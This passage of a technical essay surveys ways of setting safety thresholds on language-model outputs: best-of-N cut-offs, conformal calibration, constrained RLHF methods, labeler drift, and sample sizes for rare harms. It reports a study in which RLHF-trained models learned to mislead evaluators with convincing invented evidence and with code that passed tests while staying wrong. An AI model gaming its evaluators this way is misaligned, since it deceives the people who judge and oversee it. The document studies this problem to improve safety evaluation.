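| Two batches of 16, raised cut-offs | 1,053 | 63 | 548 | 336 |
| Two batches of 16, cut-off at zero | 1,510 | 225 | 73 | 192 |

The cautious version reduced false acceptances by 70%, from 210 to 63, while the mean true score fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. The batches did not contribute to this reduction, since the same batches with a cut-off of zero produced 225 false acceptances. A developer could presumably get much the same protection by applying a raised cut-off to ordinary best-of-32. The batches do save time, and with a cut-off of zero they reduced the average from 7.98 seconds to 6.16.

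The protection also has a bigger downside than the mean score suggests. The system failed to approve 548 acceptable texts, up from 74. If it withheld everything it didn't approve, it would return nothing for 44% of prompts, and 62% of the withheld texts would have been acceptable. The mean score hardly moved, probably because it includes texts that never reached the cut-off. Part of the 70% reduction comes from approving fewer texts. Among the approved texts, the unacceptable share fell by about half, from 12% to 5.6%.

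Even a cut-off of zero is useful if the system can return no text. Ordinary best-of-32 picked an unacceptable text 387 times. Withholding the texts with negative scores would have stopped 177 of these, but also 74 acceptable ones.

### What the raised cut-offs control

To set the cut-offs, Rho and Lee collect the reward model's scores for many answers to hard prompts. Let $F(r)$ be the share of these scores at or below $r$. The cut-off $\tau_N$ for N answers satisfies

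$$[F(\tau_N)]^N = F(0), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \tau_N = F^{-1}\big(F(0)^{1/N}\big).$$

The first equation sets the chance that all N scores are at or below the cut-off equal to the chance that a single score is at or below zero. Suppose 98% of the scores are below zero and the system generates 16 answers. Since $0.98^{1/16}$ is 0.9987, the cut-off is the 99.87th percentile of the scores. The system then approves at least one answer to a hard prompt 2% of the time, as it would with a single answer and a cut-off of zero. In the experiment, the cut-offs were 0.599 for 16 answers and 0.748 for 32.

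Checking after every batch weakens this slightly, because the system gets several chances to approve an answer. Under the same assumptions, two batches of 16 raise the 2% to 3%, and eight batches of four raise it to about 5%.

A more serious problem is that $F$ describes the reward model's own scores. Rho and Lee generated 150 answers to each of 500 prompts and used a statistical test to find the hard prompts, those with almost no positive scores. At their settings, a prompt counted as hard only if at most one of its answers scored above zero. If the reward model overrates a whole class of dangerous answers, a prompt that elicits them will have many positive scores and won't count as hard. The calibration therefore leaves out the prompts on which the reward model is most mistaken. The cut-off limits how often the system approves answers to hard prompts, but it doesn't bound the share of approved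 answers that people would reject.

The highest cut-offs also depend on very few scores. Even if all 500 prompts had counted as hard, at most about 16 of the 75,000 scores would have been above the cut-off for 32 answers.

### Calibrating against people's judgments

Bounding the true error takes judgments that the reward model hasn't learned from. Conformal methods choose a cut-off by comparing new answers with a held-out set that people, or some other trusted standard, have already judged. Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, apply the idea to deciding which outputs of a model to trust. For each new answer, their method counts the unacceptable answers in the held-out set that score at least as high. With n held-out answers, it computes

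$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of unacceptable held-out answers scoring at least as high}}{n+1}.$$

If four of the 999 held-out answers are unacceptable and score at least as high as the new answer, p is 0.005. A small p means that unacceptable answers rarely score this well.

The method then sorts the p-values of a group of m new answers, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most $\alpha k/m$, and approves the k answers with the smallest p-values. Suppose there are 100 new answers and the developer will tolerate an error rate of 10% ($\alpha = 0.1$). If the 20th smallest p-value is at most 0.02, the method approves at least 20 answers. The method guarantees that, on average, at most 10% of the approved answers are unacceptable.

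Since the guarantee holds for any model, a developer can treat the whole best-of-16 procedure as the model. For each held-out prompt, the system generates 16 answers, and people judge the one the reward model picks. Their judgments then reflect the overrated answers that best-of-N tends to select, which calibrating on the model's own scores would miss.

The main assumption is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the held-out cases and the new case must be equally likely. This fails if users start asking about other topics or learn to trick the system. It also fails if the developer trains the language model further against the same reward model, because the new answers may exploit its errors in new ways. The developer would then need fresh labels.

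The guarantee is also an average over all kinds of prompt, which *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) calls "marginal". Fewer than 10% of a system's approved answers could be unacceptable overall, even if the rate was 2% for answers about cooking and 40% for answers about medicine.

Calibration can't make a poor reward model better at telling good answers from bad ones. *ConformalGuard* (2026), a study of language models as phishing detectors, notes that calibration selects a cut-off without improving the order of the scores. If good and bad answers get similar scores, the method meets its guarantee by approving very few answers.

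### Limiting the worst outcomes, and handling a stream

An error rate counts a mildly unhelpful answer and a lethal one equally. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, instead have people rate how bad each answer is. The system generates candidate answers to each prompt, and an automatic scorer removes those whose harm scores exceed a cut-off. For each held-out prompt, the method records the worst human rating among the remaining candidates. It then chooses the most permissive cut-off that keeps a measure of these worst ratings below a limit, with an allowance for sampling error. This measure could be the average rating over the worst 10% of prompts.

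This suits best-of-N well because the limit covers the worst remaining candidate, and therefore whichever one the system picks. If no candidate remains, the system withholds an answer. The guarantee holds however much the automatic scorer disagrees with people, although a bad scorer will make the system withhold answers more often. But people must rate all N candidates for every held-out prompt, so 500 prompts with 16 candidates each would take 8,000 ratings. The method also assumes that prompts are independent draws from one unchanging population, and Chen and colleagues prove the guarantee only as the number of held-out prompts approaches infinity.

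Gui and colleagues' method needs a group of answers to sort, whereas a chatbot's answers have to be shown or withheld one at a time. Two papers adapt the method to this setting. *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* (2025) tests a version on question answering with 400 held-out answers. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025) adds each new case to the calibration set once its true label is known. In a deployed system, someone would have to supply those labels, including for answers that users never saw.

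Other methods calibrate different decisions. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes COIN, which keeps the error rate among accepted answers below a limit with high probability. This is a stronger guarantee than keeping it there on average. *SAFER* (2025) finds the smallest number of samples that is likely enough to include an acceptable answer, and abstains if even the maximum number allowed is not. This helps when a prompt needs more than one sample, but the system still has to find the acceptable answer among them.

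### Training on single labels

Developers can also use accept/reject labels to change the language model itself. *KTO* (2024) introduced a loss for single answers that people have marked as desirable or undesirable. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after two psychologists who studied how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. Like DPO, it uses the log-ratio $r_\theta(x,y) = \ln\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ as an implicit reward. As *MR-Align* (2025) sets out, it minimizes the average of $\lambda_y - v(x,y)$, where

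$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable,}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable.}\end{cases}$$

The baseline $z_0$ estimates how far the model has moved from its starting point on average. $\beta$ controls how quickly the value levels off, and the weight $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ for desirable answers and $\lambda_U$ for undesirable ones. A developer can adjust these two weights to compensate when one label is much more common than the other. Training makes desirable answers more probable and undesirable ones less probable. In the experiments in *KTO*, this method did as well as or better than methods that learn from comparisons, although each label covers only one answer. The format suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, provided the developer can deal with uneven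 participation.

However, the trained model doesn't contain a threshold that a system could use to withhold answers. A positive implicit reward means only that training has made an answer more probable. The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt must add up to one before and after training, so the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, averaged over answers from the starting model, is exactly one. If training changes these probabilities at all, some answers get a positive implicit reward and others a negative one, even if every answer is excellent or every answer is dangerous.

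The same constraint affects what the model learns from bad answers. If people mark all four drain-cleaner mixtures as undesirable, training lowers their probabilities, so other responses must become more likely. Unless the data include a refusal or a safe alternative, the labels for that prompt don't determine which ones.

The labels must also come from actual judgments of acceptability. Rho and Lee point out that researchers often treat the winner of a comparison as desirable. In the drain-cleaner example, doing so would teach the model to recommend the least dangerous mixture.

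Some methods combine comparisons with safety labels. *BSO* (2026) describes SafeDPO, which swaps the two answers before running DPO if people preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one. SafeDPO also widens the required gap on pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer. Swapping can't help when both answers are unsafe, because there is no safe answer to put first.

### A cost limit instead of a single score

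The cost model that Dai and colleagues trained is one half of their 2023 method, Safe RLHF, which separates helpfulness from harmlessness starting at the labeling stage. For each prompt, the model in training wrote three to six answers. Labelers gave each answer a safety label, then compared the answers in pairs twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan ranks above a refusal on helpfulness but below it on harmlessness.

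Labelers agreed with one another more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69.0% and 66.5% of judgments, respectively) than when they gave a single overall preference (61.7%).

The helpfulness comparisons train an ordinary reward model R. The harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels together train the cost model C, with the loss given earlier, which puts the boundary between safe and unsafe at a cost of zero. Ideally, the language model would then maximize helpfulness without ever giving an answer on the wrong side of that boundary:

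$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad C(x,y)\le 0 \ \text{ for every prompt and answer.}$$

No training procedure can check every possible answer, so Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead:

$$\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0,$$

where d adjusts how strict the limit is. To enforce it, they subtract λ times the cost from the reward during training. The multiplier λ grows while the average cost is above the limit and shrinks once the model complies, so the developer doesn't have to guess the right penalty in advance.

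Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, an early open model. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers. On the evaluation prompts, the share of answers that labelers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human evaluators also rated the final model as more helpful, by 364 points on the Elo scale used for chess players. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalties, from 0.01 to 100, but none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjustable penalty.

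They also tried using the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, and this reduced harm much less. The comparisons therefore seem useful alongside the labels. From comparisons, a model whose answers are all unsafe can still learn which are less harmful and shift toward those.

Pairs with two unsafe answers must have been common in the first round. If Alpaca-7B answers harmfully 53% of the time, two independent answers to the same prompt are both harmful at least 28% of the time, and more often if some prompts are more likely than others to get harmful answers.

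*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that the comparisons outweigh the labels. For k answers to a prompt there are k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k labels, so the cost model may classify a harmless answer as unsafe because another answer is safer. The paper gives two examples of this. But the explanation doesn't fit the loss that Dai and colleagues published, where every comparison comes with two label terms. Six answers produce 15 comparison terms and 30 label terms. The comparisons and labels also don't conflict, since costs of −3 and −1 satisfy both a comparison and two "safe" labels. Ordinary error is a simpler explanation, as cost models trained on data from the later rounds misclassify about 15% of answers.

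### An average can hide severe failures

A more basic weakness of limiting the average cost is that safe answers can offset unsafe ones, which Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model answers one prompt at a cost of −10 and another at a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit even though its second answer is unsafe. They also trained a model whose average cost started below zero, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Limiting the average cost did not make the model any safer, because it already met the limit.

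Their alternative, RePO, counts only the costs above zero. It maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y) - \lambda\,\max\{C(x,y),0\}\big]$$

with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the example, the two penalties are 0 and 5, so the very safe answer can't offset the unsafe one. The weight λ never decreases, and it keeps growing, up to a fixed ceiling, as long as any sampled answer is unsafe.

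| Starting model and training | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before safety training | 6.24 | 44% | 24% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 91% | 51% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before safety training | 7.51 | 42% | 22% |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 77% | 46% |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91% | 69% |

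The Alpaca results support the argument best, because RePO and Safe RLHF reached similar average costs but Safe RLHF left more than twice as many answers with a cost above zero. With Llama, RePO also had a much lower average cost than Safe RLHF, so it's harder to tell how much the new penalty mattered.

The last two columns differ partly because GPT-4 judged mostly different prompts. But the cost-model column is probably too optimistic anyway, since the same cost model supplied the penalty during training. In both columns, RePO made unsafe answers rarer but did not eliminate them. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) still uses an average limit, on the grounds that a limit on every possible response is hard to optimize with neural networks.

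### Later constraints on harm

Two more recent methods try to control more than the average. In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) leave the language model unchanged and track the safety cost while it writes, aiming for each answer to be safe with a probability approaching one. This is much closer to a limit on every answer, but "safe" here means safe according to the tracked cost, so an answer can still be unsafe if that cost is wrong.

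Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. Their method, RAD, sorts each model's costs from lowest to highest and compares them at every position q. If $Q_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $Q_\theta$ are the sorted costs of the reference model and the trained model, the constraint is

$$\int_0^1 \max\{Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q) - Q_\theta(q),\,0\}\,dq \ \ge\ \kappa.$$

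In their experiments, RAD was less harmful than Safe RLHF and about as helpful, including on harmful requests unlike those in training. But the constraint adds up only the positions where the new model is better. In Peng and colleagues' example, the reference model's costs are 0 and 0, and the new model's are −10 and 5. The integral is 5, so the new model passes for any κ up to 5, although its worst answer has become unsafe. A weighted version can emphasize the highest costs most, which makes this kind of compensation harder. Even then, the standard is relative, so a model can improve greatly on an unsafe reference without being safe.

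*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) introduces HC-RLHF, which adds a statistical safety test. The method sets aside some prompts before training, trains the model under a deliberately strict cost limit, then computes the costs of the model's answers to the reserved prompts. The model passes if an upper confidence bound on the average cost is within the actual limit; otherwise, the method returns no model. An unsafe model passes with probability at most δ, provided the average is roughly normally distributed and future prompts resemble the reserved ones.

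With δ set to 10%, none of 30 trials returned an unsafe model, which is encouraging but still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5%. The method doesn't resolve the objection about averages. "Unsafe" here means that the average cost is too high, so a model that passes could still give some terrible answers.

Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on harmlessness comparisons. They dropped the safety-label terms, which they thought artificially inflated the costs of harmful answers. Without those terms, a cost of zero no longer marks the boundary between safe and unsafe answers, so the test gives high confidence only that the average cost is below a threshold with no established connection to safety.

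A developer could instead apply the same held-out test to people's safety labels. If labelers find no unsafe answers among 300 answers to randomly chosen prompts, the true rate of unsafe answers on similar prompts is below 1% with 95% confidence. This bounds how often the model answers unsafely, so very safe answers can't compensate for dangerous ones. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 labels, again with no unsafe answers.

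## Whether an acceptability threshold is an absolute safety floor

Testing a model against people's safety labels makes sense only if the labels mark a fixed line between acceptable and unacceptable answers. A strong argument for accept/reject labels is that they let people reject every answer in a set, such as the four dangerous drain-cleaner mixtures, whereas a comparison still produces a winner. The usual model of the labeler also assumes that the verdict on one answer doesn't depend on how bad the others are.

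An acceptability label is absolute because the labeler compares an answer with a standard instead of with another answer. An absolute safety floor also requires that the standard stay the same over time and that people agree on whose standard counts. Labelers must be able to see the harm, and there must be enough labels to detect rare harms.

### Standards that move with what labelers see

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some students, blue dots became rarer after the first 200, and by the end they were calling dots blue that they had earlier called "not blue". Students who saw a constant mix didn't change. The effect persisted when the experimenters warned students that blue dots would become rarer, told them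 to be consistent, and paid them for consistency. It also appeared in moral judgments. People playing members of an ethics board judged 240 research proposals, and when unethical proposals became rarer, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

When a safety team trains away a model's worst answers, it changes what labelers see, much as the experimenters changed what the students saw. Labelers may then start to reject borderline answers that they used to accept. If so, the rejection rate would understate the improvement, and labels from different rounds would reflect different thresholds. The rise in "both are bad" votes on unchanged chatbots is consistent with this, though those voters may simply have noticed more flaws.

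Studies of airport baggage screening and medical images had found the opposite, that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, traced the difference to feedback. They had people judge coloured dots, with or without being told after each dot whether they were right. When the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%, people without feedback called more of the ambiguous dots blue, while people with feedback called fewer of them blue. Their ability to tell the colours apart hardly changed, so the shift was in their threshold. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice that they keep answering "no" and compensate, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are false alarms and become more reluctant to answer "yes".

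For harmful answers, the second shift is more dangerous, and it is also better established. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis covering 62 outcomes, found that larger differences in prevalence move the threshold further, and that feedback increases the shift. Few of the experiments used a prevalence below 1%, but the harms developers fear most are probably rarer than that.

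The widening that Levari and colleagues found is less consistent. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked novices and medical professionals to find blast cells, which are often a sign of leukaemia, in images of blood. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to report blast cells when the cells became rarer, though the professionals shifted less. Without feedback, neither group shifted much. Earlier results suggest that widening is most reliable for categories without a clear reference standard, such as "blue" or "unethical", and "acceptable" seems to be such a category.

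The order in which labelers see answers may also affect their thresholds. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin-lesion images, the effects of prevalence and feedback carried over from one block of images to the next. A labeler who has just finished a batch of harmful answers may therefore apply a different threshold to the next batch than one who has been reading recipes.

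### Drift, noise and fatigue

None of those experiments used AI output. The closest test that did is *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), in which 63 researchers rated AI-generated research ideas from 0 to 10 in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each researcher also rated the same human-written idea in both rounds, without knowing in advance that it would return. Ratings of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points on average, but the confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so the study doesn't establish a shared drift.

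Individual researchers' ratings were very inconsistent, with a typical error of 1.6 points per rating. If a developer set a pass mark on this scale, an idea that a researcher really places one point above the mark would fail about a quarter of the time. Zhang and colleagues also tuned an AI system to the first-round ratings and used it to choose the second set of ideas. The second set's apparent improvement disappeared when they subtracted each person's change on the repeated idea. That correction relies on a single noisy comparison per person, so it can't rule out a real improvement.

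The evidence on fatigue is suggestive. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people through successive batches of labeling. The average length of a run of identical labels rose from about 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9, and long runs became more common in the batches where agreement fell most steeply. Runs also get longer if one label becomes more common, so the longer runs don't prove that people had stopped thinking.

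Attention checks can miss a gradual decline. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes a crowd worker who labeled about 120 images almost perfectly before deteriorating sharply, and failed four of ten checks. Another worker's accuracy fell in the second half of the session and then partly recovered, but they passed eight checks. The researchers chose these workers because their accuracy drifted, so the examples don't show how common the problem is.

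Mood could do more damage than fatigue if it affects many labelers in the same way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that stressful working conditions could shift labelers' preferences in a shared direction, which averaging would not remove. They propose an audit but report no measurements, so this remains a hypothesis.

### Calibration items, anchors and feedback

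A developer can detect drift in labelers' acceptability threshold by hiding repeated answers among the new ones. If labelers accept 70% of the repeated answers in March and 60% in June, their threshold has moved, because the answers are the same. Detecting a change of that size reliably takes about 350 independent labels in each month. Hidden repeats can't show whether the March or June threshold was right.

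Labelers' impressions are a poor guide to whether their labels have shifted. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing habits in research papers, reports that one labeler felt increasingly annoyed by the passages, but that person's labels showed no overall shift.

Fixed examples, often called anchors, are meant to hold the threshold in place. Lyu, Levari and colleagues tested something similar by having people sort shapes into two invented categories, "Bouba" (rounded) and "Kiki" (bumpy). People first read definitions and saw examples of both categories. Their thresholds still moved when Boubas became rare, and in separate control experiments examples made no difference to the shift. But the example shapes came from well inside each category. Anchors close to the threshold, which labelers could consult throughout, might work better.

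Feedback on items with known labels, called gold items, turns personal standards into a shared one. People judging dots drew the line between blue and purple in different places without feedback but in nearly the same place with it, because the experimenters had decided what counted as blue. But feedback also makes people miss more targets when targets are rare.

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) looked for a way around this with 290 people searching for blast cells on a commercial labeling platform. A third of the images were gold items with feedback, and the researchers varied the share of blasts among them. Blasts always made up 20% of the unlabeled images. When they also made up 20% of the gold items, people missed roughly 35–40% of the blasts and wrongly flagged 10–15% of the normal cells. When they made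 up 50% of the gold items, people missed fewer blasts and wrongly flagged more normal cells, which brought the two error rates much closer. A developer who chooses the mix of gold items therefore also chooses a threshold, perhaps without realizing it.

Adding labelers doesn't reliably fix a shared bias. In an earlier experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalyzed, students who knew that only 10% of the cells were blasts missed 51.1% of the blasts. Taking a majority vote raised the miss rate further. If every blast were equally hard to spot, a majority of seven such students would miss 52%, and larger groups would miss even more.

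What helped most was asking people for a probability instead of a yes or no, and then correcting the answers with the gold items. If $p$ is the stated probability, the corrected probability $f(p)$ satisfies

$$\ln\frac{f(p)}{1-f(p)} = a\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b,$$

where the researchers choose $a$ and $b$ to fit the known labels. They corrected each person's answers, averaged nine of them, and then corrected the average. With gold items at 20% blasts, the group missed about 9% of the blasts, compared with 28% for yes-or-no votes, and wrongly flagged only about 3% of the normal cells. Correcting individuals without correcting the average made the misses worse.

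This method needs reliable labels for the gold items. Specialists had already decided which cells were blasts, but a gold label for acceptability is somebody's decision about what to accept, and the correction adjusts everyone else's judgments to match it.

### Whose threshold counts

Ghafouri and colleagues studied annotators who rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, 18.6% of majority harm verdicts flipped. The less consistent half gave ratings 13 points lower on average, so this seemingly routine data cleaning made the standard stricter. It isn't obvious that the stricter standard is right. Part of the pattern may come from the scale itself, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

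Some of the inconsistency is hard to justify by an annotator's values. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls, and 0 to a reworded request for essentially the same thing. In 16.7% of comparisons between prompts with equivalent meaning, the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

Even with perfectly consistent labelers, the developer has to choose how to combine their thresholds. Suppose ten such labelers judge the bathroom answers, whose utilities are 2, 1, 0 and −1. Six have a threshold of 0.5 and three have a threshold of 1.5. The tenth has asthma, wants far more warnings than any of the answers gives, and has a threshold of 4.

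| Rule | Threshold | Answer A | Answer B | Answers C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.5 | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Mean threshold | 1.15 | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Strictest tenth | 4 | Reject | Reject | Reject |

Answer B, which leaves out the advice to open a window, passes under the majority rule but fails under the other two. The mean also depends heavily on the tenth labeler. If that labeler's threshold were 2.4 instead of 4, the mean would be 0.99 and B would pass.

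A reward model trained on pooled accept/reject labels applies the majority rule by default, because its cut-off is a margin of zero, where half of labelers accept the answer. Requiring nine in ten to accept would raise the cut-off to ln 9, or 2.2, which would exclude an answer with A's earlier margin of 1.5. A strict rule protects people with unusual vulnerabilities, but it is sensitive to labeling mistakes. If ten labelers each independently have a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a good answer, there is a 40% chance that at least one will reject it. More data can make the estimate under each rule more precise but can't determine which rule to use.

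Written rules can give labelers a shared standard to apply in place of their own taste, though the developer still has to decide who writes the rules. A vague rule may also hide disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both could apply their own reading consistently and pass every repeated-item check. Finding such differences requires other methods, such as comparing groups of labelers across many items or asking people how they understood the rule.

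Rules also tend to change once people apply them. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), nine people wrote criteria for a language model's outputs and then graded the outputs. Five of them wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two people, for example, had required every item in a list to be a proper noun, but relaxed this to most items after seeing the outputs. The researchers call this "criteria drift" and doubt that more grading time would end it. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports similar changes among experts and ordinary users, but asks how much of this was real drift and how much was a reaction to the particular outputs they saw.

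A developer can manage such changes by numbering each version of the rules and having people relabel a sample of old answers whenever the rules change, which keeps the standard explicit even though it can still change.

Graded severity is another way to deal with personal thresholds. The developer asks how bad an answer could be, from "wastes the user's time" to "could kill someone", rather than whether it is acceptable, and then sets one cut-off for everybody. The ten labelers might disagree about whether to accept B but agree that D could kill someone. The cut-off is then shared, provided that labelers understand the levels in the same way, which numbers without descriptions don't ensure. One annotator in the data that Ghafouri and colleagues studied rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

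### Harms that labelers can't see

A labeler who doesn't know that bleach and ammonia produce a poisonous gas may accept answer D. If most labelers don't know this, D will pass a majority vote, even when their standard is stable and widely shared.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured how often people accept wrong answers. Thirty-five people had three minutes to check an answer about a long passage, and ten computing students had ten minutes to check a program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers they accepted from a model before and after reinforcement learning.

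| Task and source of the reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6 | 47.9 |

The models barely became more accurate. The question-answering model learned to support wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence, and the programming model wrote less readable code that still passed the students' own tests.

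The result has become less secure as evidence about ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the training procedure had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models were not given the passages at all. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct. When they reran the version based on Chatbot Arena votes, using full passages, a newer model and other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators can't check everything either.

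The criticism is convincing for the question-answering experiments. For programming, Chandna and colleagues found that about a third of the prompts had been cut short, but they didn't rerun the training. They also didn't repeat the human study, and their criticism doesn't undermine the first column of the table. That column shows that before any reinforcement learning, people with limited time accepted between 30% and 47% of the wrong answers. A reward model trained on those labels would learn that these answers were acceptable, and calibrating its cut-off against more labels of the same kind wouldn't reveal the mistake.

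Other studies also suggest that convincing text makes errors harder to catch. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on human feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, but also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language. The study did not measure whether this language led people to accept errors. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested this more directly and found that people judged more AI answers correct when they also saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. Showing labelers such explanations could therefore weaken their judgment.

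Paying people to be accurate doesn't seem to be enough. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), where people checked labels suggested by an AI system, performance bonuses made no meaningful difference. People with favourable attitudes to AI left more of its errors uncorrected.

Expert review addresses the problem more directly, because a chemist will notice the poisonous gas. It also changes whose standard the labels represent, but experts don't always share a standard. The three specialists who classified the 748 blood-cell images for the study of novices and professionals all agreed on only 547 (73%). Experts also need enough time. In the question-answering task, the correct answers came from groups of three to five people working without a time limit, which is seldom practical for a whole training set.

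### Harms too rare to count

Suppose, finally, that a perfect labeler judges randomly chosen answers by a fixed and agreed standard. If the true rate of unacceptable answers is $p$, the chance of finding none among $n$ independent answers is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence bound:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With 3,000 answers, this gives the earlier figure of about 0.1%. The table shows the number of labels needed for lower rates, assuming two minutes per answer and a working year of 2,000 hours.

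| Rate to rule out | Labels, all "acceptable" | Labeling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 5 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 50 years |

If the labeler finds one unacceptable answer, the number of labels in the last row rises to about 4.7 million. Even low rates matter because popular systems answer many prompts. At 100 million answers a day, a rate of one in a thousand means 100,000 unacceptable answers daily, and one in a million means 100.

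Real labelers make mistakes. If they miss a fraction $u$ of the unacceptable answers and wrongly flag a fraction $v$ of the acceptable ones, the share of answers that they flag is

$$f = p(1-u) + (1-p)\,v.$$

The bound is weaker when labelers miss unacceptable answers. If they miss 51% of them, as the students did with blast cells, 3,000 answers without a flag bound the true rate only at 0.2%. If they never recognize a certain kind of harm, the labels put no bound on how often it occurs.

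False flags cause more trouble when unacceptable answers are very rare. Suppose one answer in a million is unacceptable, and labelers miss half of these and wrongly flag one acceptable answer in a thousand, which would be remarkably careful work. Among three million answers, they would correctly flag one or two and wrongly flag about 3,000. Subtracting the expected number of false flags doesn't solve the problem, because even if the developer knew the false-flag rate exactly, random variation would leave a standard error of about 37 in a million on an estimate of one in a million. Measuring the false-flag rate precisely enough for this subtraction would itself take millions of answers known to be acceptable.

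Errors can also cancel out, so a labeler that makes many mistakes can still produce an accurate estimate. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) describes an AI model that classified tweets as hateful or not. It labeled 43.0% as hateful, the correct share, although it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others. With the same error rates, the estimate for a harm that occurs once in a million answers would be about 24%.

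Having experts check the flagged answers takes little work and removes most of the false alarms. If the experts wrongly uphold 1% of the 3,000 false alarms, about 30 remain, alongside the one or two real cases. But the experts never see the unacceptable answers that the first labelers missed. Grading severity helps the developer count lethal answers separately from useless ones, but it doesn't reduce the number of labels needed.

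The developer can reduce the number of labels further by sampling prompts where harm is likely. If all the unacceptable answers come from 1% of prompts, such as those about chemicals or medicines, an overall rate of one in a million corresponds to one in 10,000 within that group. A perfect labeler could rule out that rate with 30,000 labels instead of three million. But the calculation assumes that the other 99% of prompts never produce an unacceptable answer, and checking that assumption to the same standard would take about three million labels.
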